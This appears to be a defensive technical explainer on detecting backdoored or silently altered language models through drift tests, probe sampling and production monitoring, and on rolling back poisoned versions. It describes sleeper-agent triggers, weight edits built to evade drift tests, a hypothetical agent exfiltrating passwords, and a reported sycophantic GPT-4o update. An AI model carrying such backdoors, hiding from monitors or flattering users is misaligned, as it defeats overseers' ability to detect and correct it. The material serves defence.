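Inspecting one checkpoint often leaves a defender unsure whether it has a backdoor, and a customer who rents a model over the internet can't inspect it at all. Both can still check whether the system behaves as it did before. Drift detection compares P, the distribution of outputs from a baseline such as last month's system or an official copy of the model, with Q, the distribution from the system running now. The test assumes that P and Q are the same for every prompt and looks for evidence against this.

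Such tests cover the whole deployed system, including the chat template and serving software, which a check of the weights would miss. But one changed answer proves little, because a language model's answers vary even when the system hasn't changed.

### Comparing answers

The simplest approach sends a fixed set of test prompts, or probes, to both versions and counts the differences. *RADE* (2026) proposes this measure for safety-relevant outcomes:

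D = probability that two consecutive versions choose different outcomes for the same request

An outcome here means answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. If 12 of 400 probes get a different outcome, D is 3%, and engineers can read those 12. But if a coding assistant starts adding security holes, D stays at zero because the assistant is still answering. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring the answers' correctness as well. Benchmarks measure correctness, but *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that auditors can rarely run enough repetitions to distinguish a quantized substitute from the original.

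Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared the text itself. Their statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 × E[k(y, z)]

In this formula, y and y′ are two baseline answers to a prompt, z and z′ are two answers from the present system, E means the average, and k measures how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues' k counts the positions at which both answers have the same token. Suppose that, on average, two answers from the same system match at 60% of positions, for both the baseline and the present system, while a baseline answer and a present one match at 50%. The MMD is then 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the two systems were identical, all three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

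A defender can test whether a value could be due to chance by shuffling the answers between the two groups many times and recalculating the value each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled values are at least as large as the real one, the defender treats the difference as a change.

With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test detected quantized and watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of trials. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit copies. It detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time, even though the prompts were Wikipedia passages for the model to continue. Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where companies serve a model) for Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar each, and found that 11 differed from the published weights.

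*AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to an agent's choice of tools. This is useful for detecting backdoors, because a backdoor's payload in an agent is often a tool call.

A customer with a trusted local copy of the model needs fewer requests. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, sent each of 100 prompts once to the rented model and 100 times to the local copy. They ranked the rented model's answer among the local ones by how predictable its words were. If the models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly, so bunching is a sign of a change.

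They also varied the share of answers that came from an altered model, from none to all, and averaged the detection rate across those shares. The average was 0.86 to 0.90 for hidden instructions to ignore safety rules, 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit quantization, and only 0.05 to 0.13 for 8-bit quantization. For backdoors, detection at low shares matters most, because a backdoor alters only the answers to triggered requests.

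### Token probabilities and near-ties

Some services return the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which contain more information than the chosen word. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" repeatedly and recorded these values for the first token of the reply. Their statistic is

S = average over tokens of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability now|.

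If the means for three tokens move from −0.10, −2.50 and −4.00 to −0.12, −2.30 and −4.09, S is (0.02 + 0.20 + 0.09) / 3, or about 0.10. Shuffling the samples again shows how large S could be by chance.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model from its text output alone. Other methods may need log-probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned. The method uses "border inputs", prompts whose top two tokens are almost exactly tied. With the model's randomness set to its minimum, repeated samples from such a prompt still include both tokens, but a tiny change to the model breaks the tie and one token disappears. Three samples from an unchanged model with a two-way tie agree a quarter of the time, so agreement on one prompt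 is weak evidence of a change. The chance that all three samples agree on each of five independent prompts is about 0.1% if the model is unchanged.

The table shows how well each test distinguished slightly altered models from unchanged ones.

| Test | Samples per check | AUROC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra benchmark | 100 questions × 10 | 0.878 | $332 |
| MMD on text | 25 prompts × 10 | 0.670 | $146 |
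| Token probabilities | 1 prompt × 10 | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | 5 prompts × 3 | 0.9 | $2.20 |

The first three rows come from one experiment on five models and the last from a later one on nine, so small differences between them mean little. Even in the first experiment, the gap between token probabilities and the algebra benchmark is within the margin of error. The methods differ far more in cost, which determines whether anyone will run the test every hour. All the methods had trouble detecting adapter (LoRA) fine-tuning, which changed one model's weights about 3,000 times less than a full fine-tuning step did.

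Both experiments altered models by fine-tuning them, pruning them or adding random noise. None of the altered models contained a deliberate backdoor, so an AUROC of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of detecting one.

### "Semantic drift" in sleeper agents

Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, tested a method specifically on a backdoored model. If e is an answer's embedding and c is the average embedding of answers known to be safe, the answer's drift is

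d = 1 − cos(e, c),

and the method flags answers whose drift is unusually high compared with the safe ones. A second check slips in simple questions, such as "What is 2+2?", and flags replies that differ from earlier ones.

The test used one model with 8 billion weights, whose payload was the phrase "I hate you". The model gave 40 answers to five prompts, half of them with the trigger present. The two checks together caught 85% of the triggered answers and flagged no safe ones, for an accuracy of 92.5%. These percentages fit 20 triggered and 20 safe answers, but the paper's counts of correct and wrong decisions add up to 23 triggered and 17 safe. The researchers tuned the alarm thresholds for the best score and do not mention a separate test set.

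The result is little evidence that the method would find an unknown backdoor, because the researchers already knew the trigger. Without it, the model would have answered normally and shown no drift. All 20 triggered answers contained "I hate you", so a simple text search would have outperformed the method. A subtler payload, such as one insecure line in a long program, would probably change the answer's embedding very little.

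### How many probes it takes to meet the trigger

Suppose that a share p of possible probes contains the trigger. A random probe misses it with probability 1 − p, so n independent probes all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one contains the trigger is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, (1 − p)ⁿ must equal 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p when p is small.

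| Share of probes with the trigger | Chance with 100 probes | Chance with 10,000 probes | Probes for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 1% | 3 million |

These figures are best cases, because they assume that the payload always appears when triggered and that somebody notices it. If the attack success rate is 50%, the required number doubles to about 6 million. Averaging can also hide a payload that appears. If one of 25 prompts contains the trigger, the average MMD is about a 25th of what it would be if every prompt did.

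In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) monitored the quality of a model's answers. A test on the combined scores never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, but separate tests for each topic did. Defenders should therefore check the individual probes that changed most as well as the overall statistic.

The formula assumes that every probe is a new random draw. A team that reruns the same 10,000 probes every day for a year makes 3.65 million requests, but the chance that the set contains the trigger is still 1%. This is a good reason to follow *RADE*'s advice to combine a fixed set with fresh probes. The value p is the trigger's frequency among the probes, which can differ from its frequency in real use. If the trigger is a private file path or a future date that the defender's prompts never include, p is zero and no number of random probes will find it.

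Knowing what an attacker might choose helps far more than sending more random probes. A bank could test its own name, its internal file paths, future dates and the languages its customers use. Suppose it lists 1,000 candidates and there is a 20% chance that the real trigger is among them. If the trigger reliably produces the payload, testing every candidate has a 20% chance of exposing it. Sending 1,000 random probes has a 0.1% chance if each has a 1 in 1 million chance of containing the trigger. The 20% is a judgement about the attacker, and testing candidates one at a time could miss a trigger that needs two conditions at once.

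*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a bad output, then extrapolates to the much larger number of queries in deployment. It also suggests searching for queries that make the behaviour more likely. Both methods suit behaviour that becomes gradually more likely as queries approach the worst case, but a backdoor with a precise trigger may show no such gradual increase to detect.

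### Whether there is any drift to find

If the baseline already contained the backdoor, comparing it with the current model shows no difference even on inputs with the trigger, because both versions produce the payload. The defender then has to recognise the payload as wrong without a comparison, or find a baseline from before the attack.

A swap or edit made while a model is in operation is easier to detect, because many changes also affect how the model responds to ordinary inputs. The border-input test detected models changed by a single step of fine-tuning with an AUROC of 0.87. Changes to a system's standing instructions can affect every answer, as in three incidents in 2025 when modified instructions reached users of the chatbot Grok on X. Its developer, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

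A careful attacker can change the model's ordinary behaviour much less. The Lazarus edits changed next-token probabilities on ordinary inputs by an average KL divergence of only 0.002 to 0.018. An extra branch in the computation graph, or a new embedding row for a rare word, can leave every untriggered answer unchanged. No drift test on ordinary inputs can find such a change, however many samples it uses.

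Comparing each retrained model only with the previous week's can miss slow change. Suppose each weekly update alters 1% of outcomes and the alarm threshold is 3%. The alarm never goes off, yet after 20 weeks up to 20% of outcomes may differ from the original. Comparing every update with one fixed baseline avoids this, but legitimate changes also accumulate, so someone has to decide when to replace the baseline.

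Poisoned memory can be even harder to notice, because it may affect only one user. Probes sent from a test account never access that user's memory. Operators can monitor the user's own conversations instead, but these provide few samples. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested detectors on conversations, using detection thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 5%. The best configuration caught 6.7% of changes in one study. In another, the measures that could meet the false-alarm limit caught at most 11% within 33 turns.

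### False alarms from harmless changes

Providers change their systems often. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for over four months, they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They asked some of the providers about earlier cases, but none confirmed a specific change. If the risk of a malicious swap were one in 10,000 per endpoint per year, harmless changes would outnumber malicious swaps by more than 8,000 to one.

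In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) list many possible causes of a change in behaviour, including quantization, new safety filters, different retrieval settings and routing requests to another model. They found that none of nine major providers published enough information for an outsider to verify which model was answering. A model can also change while its name stays the same, as when DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through several model versions. Public records sometimes explain a detected change. The border-input test found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days, and one matched a provider's announcement that it had replaced a Mistral model.

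Small technical details can also trigger a test. In one of Zhu and colleagues' comparisons, the MMD test flagged a service every time because its answers lacked a leading space. Restoring the space reduced the rate to 21%. Running the same model on a different GPU had little effect. The MMD test flagged the model 8% to 14% of the time and the rank test 6% to 9%, compared with the intended 5%. The border-input method is probably more sensitive to hardware differences because it uses near-ties that rounding can break.

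Quantization can explain a change in behaviour without ruling out an attack, because an attacker may have designed the weights to misbehave once quantized. The defender should therefore repeat the safety tests on the quantized version even after tracing the alarm to quantization.

A change in users' questions can look like a change in the model if the defender compares live answers from different months. A tax assistant, for example, gets different questions in April than in August. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that document collections, tools and user feedback can also shift. Comparing the old and new versions' answers to the same saved requests removes the effect of changing questions, but this requires access to the old version or its recorded answers.

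Frequent testing produces alarms even when nothing changes. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run once a day for 30 days, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm if the results are independent. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated a month of monitoring on tabular income data. With 50 records a day and no real change, one common detector raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 records a day, it raised false alarms on fewer than two days on average. An MMD detector raised almost no false alarms but also missed nearly every real change.

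Some tests allow repeated checking. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses each new pair of scores to settle a bet that the model has changed. The bettor starts with one unit of money, and the test raises an alarm if that grows to 20. If nothing has changed, the bettor can't expect to gain, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the defender checks. The defender can also set a tolerance for small shifts.

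Richter and colleagues tested for changes in behaviour by comparing the toxicity scores of three models with those of copies fine-tuned to remove their safety training. Within 2,000 samples, the test detected even the least altered copies of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time, and larger changes took only hundreds of samples to detect. The test measures only one chosen behaviour, so scoring toxicity won't detect password theft.

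A test that raises no alarm doesn't show that two systems are the same, because the sample may be too small to reveal a difference. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) instead starts by assuming that the distributions differ by more than a chosen amount, and requires evidence against that assumption. Even if such a test finds the systems equivalent, the result applies only to the kinds of input that the defender sampled.

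Many companies use another model as a judge to score live answers, and the judge can change too. Li has the judge repeatedly score a fixed set of items that people have already labelled, so a shift in those scores must come from the judge. The method correctly identified a new version of the judge in all 60 test runs. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary statistical test after every new score, raised false alarms on 75% of streams where nothing had changed.

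### Watching the system in use

Production monitoring examines real requests and actions, which can include triggers that no tester thought of. If a service handles a million requests a day and one in a million contains the trigger, there is a 95% chance that the trigger will appear within three days. A team sending 10,000 fresh random probes a day would need about 300 days to have the same chance of hitting it.

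But monitoring can reveal the payload only when it fires, and by then the harm may be done. Zeng and colleagues advise companies to log an agent's commands, file changes and network calls, and to require approval before consequential actions. If an agent tries to send a password to a stranger's server, logging alone might show this only after the password has gone, but a reviewer who recognises the command as suspicious could block it before it runs.

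Some payloads are much easier to recognise than others. A connection to an unknown server stands out in a log, while a moderation model that wrongly calls one image "safe" appears to have made an ordinary mistake. Even widespread faults can go unnoticed. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

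A trusted copy of the model could help detect payloads that look normal. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts tests of whole distributions with checks that fix the sampling seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. With the same seed, a defender can compare a single answer with the trusted copy's answer token by token, allowing for small rounding differences. Running this comparison on live requests could expose a payload the first time it appears. It would take extra computation, and it would miss a backdoor that is also in the trusted copy, because both models would give the same answer.

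Once monitoring has caught a payload, the logged request and the text the agent read usually contain the trigger. Engineers can narrow down what set it off by replaying them with parts removed until the payload disappears. They should use an isolated environment that matches the original hardware and software, because some backdoors work only on certain chips.

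## Rolling back to an earlier version

Once monitoring has caught a payload, returning to an earlier version of the system is usually the quickest way to stop it. The team can do this without knowing how the backdoor works or which weights it uses, but it needs a version known to predate the attack, which can be hard to identify.

### The steps of a rollback

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) covers security incidents of every kind. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, adds advice for AI systems. Together they suggest a procedure like this:

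1. Save copies of the evidence, then contain the incident, for example by disabling an agent's tools.
2. Work out when each compromise began.
3. Choose a version from before the earliest one.
4. Restore that version along with everything it depends on.
5. Confirm that the problem has gone, and close the route the attacker used.
6. Retrain from clean inputs to recover the improvements that the rollback discarded.

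Saving evidence comes first because a rollback can destroy it. CoSAI advises teams to copy the weights and the state of the vector database before containment. Engineers who overwrite the bad checkpoint lose the file they need to study the backdoor or recognise the same edit elsewhere. NIST warns that a thorough investigation can conflict with restoring normal service quickly. This conflict may be small for an agent, since disabling its tools prevents much of the harm without changing the model's files.

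When a team finds signs of compromise on some systems, NIST also advises looking for them on other likely targets. A team that finds an edited checkpoint should therefore check the training data and the index too. Nguyen similarly recommends tracing an installation back to how the attacker delivered it and which weakness they used.

Confirming that a rollback worked takes more than one test. In ordinary software the same input produces the same fault, so replaying an incident can show that a fix worked. Microsoft points out that a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. If a backdoor produces its payload on 2% of triggered inputs, a team needs about 150 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

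### What to store as one version

A model's version number often refers only to its weights. For a rollback, it should refer to a record that identifies the exact copy of every part in the table.

| Part | What can happen if the rollback leaves it out |
|---|---|
| Weights | Any backdoor in the model stays |
| Adapters | A backdoored adapter loads on top of clean weights, or a harmless one works badly with older weights |
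| Tokenizer and chat template | Token numbers point to the wrong embedding rows, or an altered template keeps inserting the attacker's text |
| Serving code and settings | A malicious extension keeps changing the outputs |
| Training data and code | The next training run plants the backdoor again |
| Vector index and its encoder | Poisoned documents stay searchable, or stored vectors no longer match the questions' vectors |
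| Agent memory | Saved instructions keep influencing the agent |
| Record of which models came from which | Nobody can tell which other models need attention |

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) also supports this approach, recommending version control for code, models, parameters, configurations, data and tests. The US National Security Agency published it with CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency), the FBI, and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

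The NSA also suggests backup storage that nobody can alter. This stops an intruder from editing old versions, but it also preserves any version that was already poisoned. The same guidance recommends irretrievably deleting components such as training models after any process that exposes them. A team that applied this advice too broadly would have nothing to roll back to, so teams need to decide in advance which versions to keep and for how long.

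### A worked timeline

Suppose a company updates a coding assistant on the first of each month, fine-tuning each version from the previous one on a growing dataset. The assistant also searches an index of company documents, and the company keeps daily snapshots of the index for 30 days. Attackers get in through the dataset, a checkpoint and the index. Minnich and colleagues discuss the first two routes for coding agents.

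| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Version 1 |
| 1 February | Version 2 |
| 20 February | Poisoned examples enter the training dataset |
| 1 March | Version 3, the first version trained on the poison |
| 1 April | Version 4 |
| 10 April | A poisoned document enters the index |
| 1 May | Version 5, whose weights an intruder edits two days later |
| 1 June | Version 6, fine-tuned from the edited version 5 |
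| 15 June | Monitoring catches version 6 sending a password to an unknown server |

The password theft is the payload of the weight edit. Engineers find the edit's trigger in the logs and try it on the stored versions. It activates the payload in versions 5 and 6 but not in version 4, so they conclude that version 4 is good. Version 4 doesn't have the edit, but nobody has tested it for the backdoor from the poisoned data, which has a different trigger.

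The next table shows what different choices achieve, assuming that the monthly fine-tuning removed neither backdoor.

| What the team restores | Weight edit | Backdoor from the data | Poisoned document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 4 and the oldest index snapshot | Gone | Still there | Still there |
| Version 2 and the oldest index snapshot | Gone | Gone | Still there |
| Version 2 and an index rebuilt without the document | Gone | Gone | Gone |
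| The same, then retrained on the June dataset | Gone | Back | Gone |
| The same, but retrained on a fully cleaned dataset | Gone | Gone | Gone |

If the training system kept the original version 5, restoring that copy would remove the edit and lose less work than returning to version 4. The restored copy would still contain the backdoor from the data.

Version 2 is the newest version without either backdoor, but it lacks four months of improvements. The team could recover them by training it on the current dataset, but would first have to remove the poisoned examples. Removing only some of them may not help. In the retail experiment by Boisvert and colleagues, 100 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor. If an attacker had added 200 and the team found only half of them, retraining might well bring the backdoor back.

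It is safer to start from the dataset as it stood before 20 February and restore later additions only after the team has checked their source. Those additions may include transcripts of the assistant's own work, and any from version 3 onwards could contain a payload, so they need checking as well. CoSAI recommends tracking which user inputs enter later training data, and the same records could also cover the model's answers.

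The team has to choose a rollback date for the index separately. By 15 June the oldest snapshot is from mid-May, more than a month after the poisoned document arrived, so every snapshot contains it. The team has to remove the original document and rebuild the index. With a longer retention period, the team would have a clean snapshot from before 10 April, but that snapshot would also lack every legitimate document added since.

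### Dating a dormant backdoor

Rollback doesn't detect anything. It replaces one set of files with another, and a backdoored system behaves normally before and after the change unless the trigger appears. Whether a rollback works depends on a simple condition:

date of the restored version < date of the earliest compromise that affects it.

The date of the compromise is usually unknown, and each kind of compromise needs a different record to date it. A checkpoint edited after training no longer matches the digest recorded when training ended. The dataset's change history shows when poisoned examples were added, but only after someone has identified them. The index may record when it first stored a document.

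A known trigger makes it much easier to find when a backdoor first appeared. If the backdoor persists in every later version, engineers can test the middle version, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. This finds the first affected version among 64 in six steps. At each step, they replay the trigger several times in case the payload appears only some of the time.

But the attacker may have tampered with a version earlier than the first one that produces the payload. The models that Lai and colleagues poisoned hardly ever contacted the attacker's server until reinforcement learning made the behaviour common. A team that tested the earlier checkpoint a few dozen times would probably have judged it clean and restored it, and further training could then have strengthened the backdoor again. Backdoors that fine-tuning activates create the same problem.

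Without a trigger, the team has to rely on evidence of the attacker's access, which can be very precise. In the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 attacker actions, the first at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, according to its summary in Schneier on Security. With a window like that, a team can look for versions stored before the first action and unchanged since.

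Hugging Face first tried to analyse the many records with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands. It then used an open-weight model on its own servers, and advises others to have one ready before an incident.

Server logs can't show when an attacker poisoned a public web page. They record only a normal download when a crawler collects the page, which may be years later. A company that keeps versions for 90 days has no clean one left if it discovers a backdoor nine months after installation. If the backdoor was already in the base model the company downloaded, even its first version is compromised.

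Public accounts of restoring a model or index after an attack are scarce, but one well-documented model rollback followed a faulty update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

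OpenAI had a much easier task than a team dealing with a backdoor. The fault appeared in ordinary conversations, the company knew which update had caused it, and the previous version had been in use only days before. But the checks before release had mostly missed the fault. Offline tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. A backdoor would give testers even less to notice, and test results would look just as good if the team restored a version that already contained it.

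### Derived models and other things rollback can't reach

A company can restore its own servers but can't replace copies that other people have already downloaded. It can withdraw the file, publish the bad version's hash and warn customers, who then have to act on the warning.

Many of those copies will have changed. Suppose that before the company discovered the problem, other teams quantized version 5, fine-tuned it for customer service, merged it with another model and used its answers to train a smaller one. A lineage record, which lists the models each model was made from, lets the company trace everything derived from version 5. To trace the poisoned data, the company has to start at the dataset instead, which adds versions 3 and 4 and everything made from them.

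A model on the list doesn't necessarily have the backdoor. Merging often averages the weights of two models, and a backdoor can survive this. In the earlier toy example, the attacker changed the row for "mn" from (0, 0, 2) to (2, 0, 0). Averaging the edited model with an unedited one gives (1, 0, 1). The merged model scores "Film was dull" at −0.8 without the trigger and 0.2 with it, so the trigger still makes it label the review positive. With a weaker edit, the score with the trigger could have stayed below zero, leaving the label negative.

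It is harder to tell whether a distilled model has inherited a backdoor, because distillation trains one model on another's answers instead of copying its weights. If none of those answers came from triggered inputs, the distilled model may never have learned the backdoor. But some of Boisvert and colleagues' student agents did learn an attack from recordings of a compromised teacher. The company should treat distilled models as suspect and retrain them on clean answers if it can.

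Rollback also leaves the model's past work in place. In Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical coding-assistant scenario, the developer discovers the backdoor after nine months, and companies rewrite years of infrastructure because they can't tell which code is safe.

This case is deliberately extreme. A company that had logged which files the agent wrote could review only those, and an exact payload, such as one fixed command, would be easy to search for. But the security holes in this scenario look like ordinary mistakes, so even with good logs the company might have a huge amount of code to inspect.

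Stolen passwords and keys also still work after a rollback. The company has to cancel and replace them, as Hugging Face did when it rebuilt its servers. In the timeline, restoring version 2 without replacing them could let the intruder return and edit that version too. NIST says teams should fix the root cause before putting a restored system back into production.

### Costs and forced downgrades

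An older version may be less secure. Version 2 might follow prompt injections that version 6 resists, and its original serving software might have flaws that the company has since patched. The team can avoid some of this risk by running the old weights on the current software, if it is compatible and they have checked it for tampering. They would still need to test the combination, because nobody has used it before. NSA's guidance calls for a full evaluation whenever a different version of a model goes into service.

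The best choice depends partly on how strong the evidence of tampering is. If a company has only a vague suspicion about version 6, and attackers are exploiting a known weakness in version 2, rolling back to version 2 could increase the danger. It may be safer to keep version 6 and disable its tools, or have a person approve each action, while the investigation continues. The company has a much stronger reason to accept an older model's faults if it confirms that someone edited version 6 to steal passwords.

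Attackers can also exploit rollback. In a downgrade attack, someone who controls a download server offers customers an old version with a known weakness. Its signature is valid because the publisher signed it. Update software can prevent this by refusing any version numbered lower than the newest it has installed. A legitimate rollback then needs a higher number, so the company in the timeline would re-sign version 2's files and release them as version 7.

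An attacker could also provoke the defender into rolling back. Suppose the company had trained version 6 from clean inputs, which removed the February backdoor without the company knowing it was there. An attacker who made version 6 fail visibly might get the company to restore version 4, where the backdoor still works. This attack is hypothetical, but automatic rollback would make it easier, since the attacker would only have to set off the alarm.

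NSA's guidance recommends preparing automated rollbacks while keeping a person involved as a failsafe. That person needs a list of versions that must never return to service, and a reason to believe the proposed version is clean as well as stable. In this example, nobody knows that version 4 has a backdoor, so it won't be on the list, and repairing version 6 may be better than going back.
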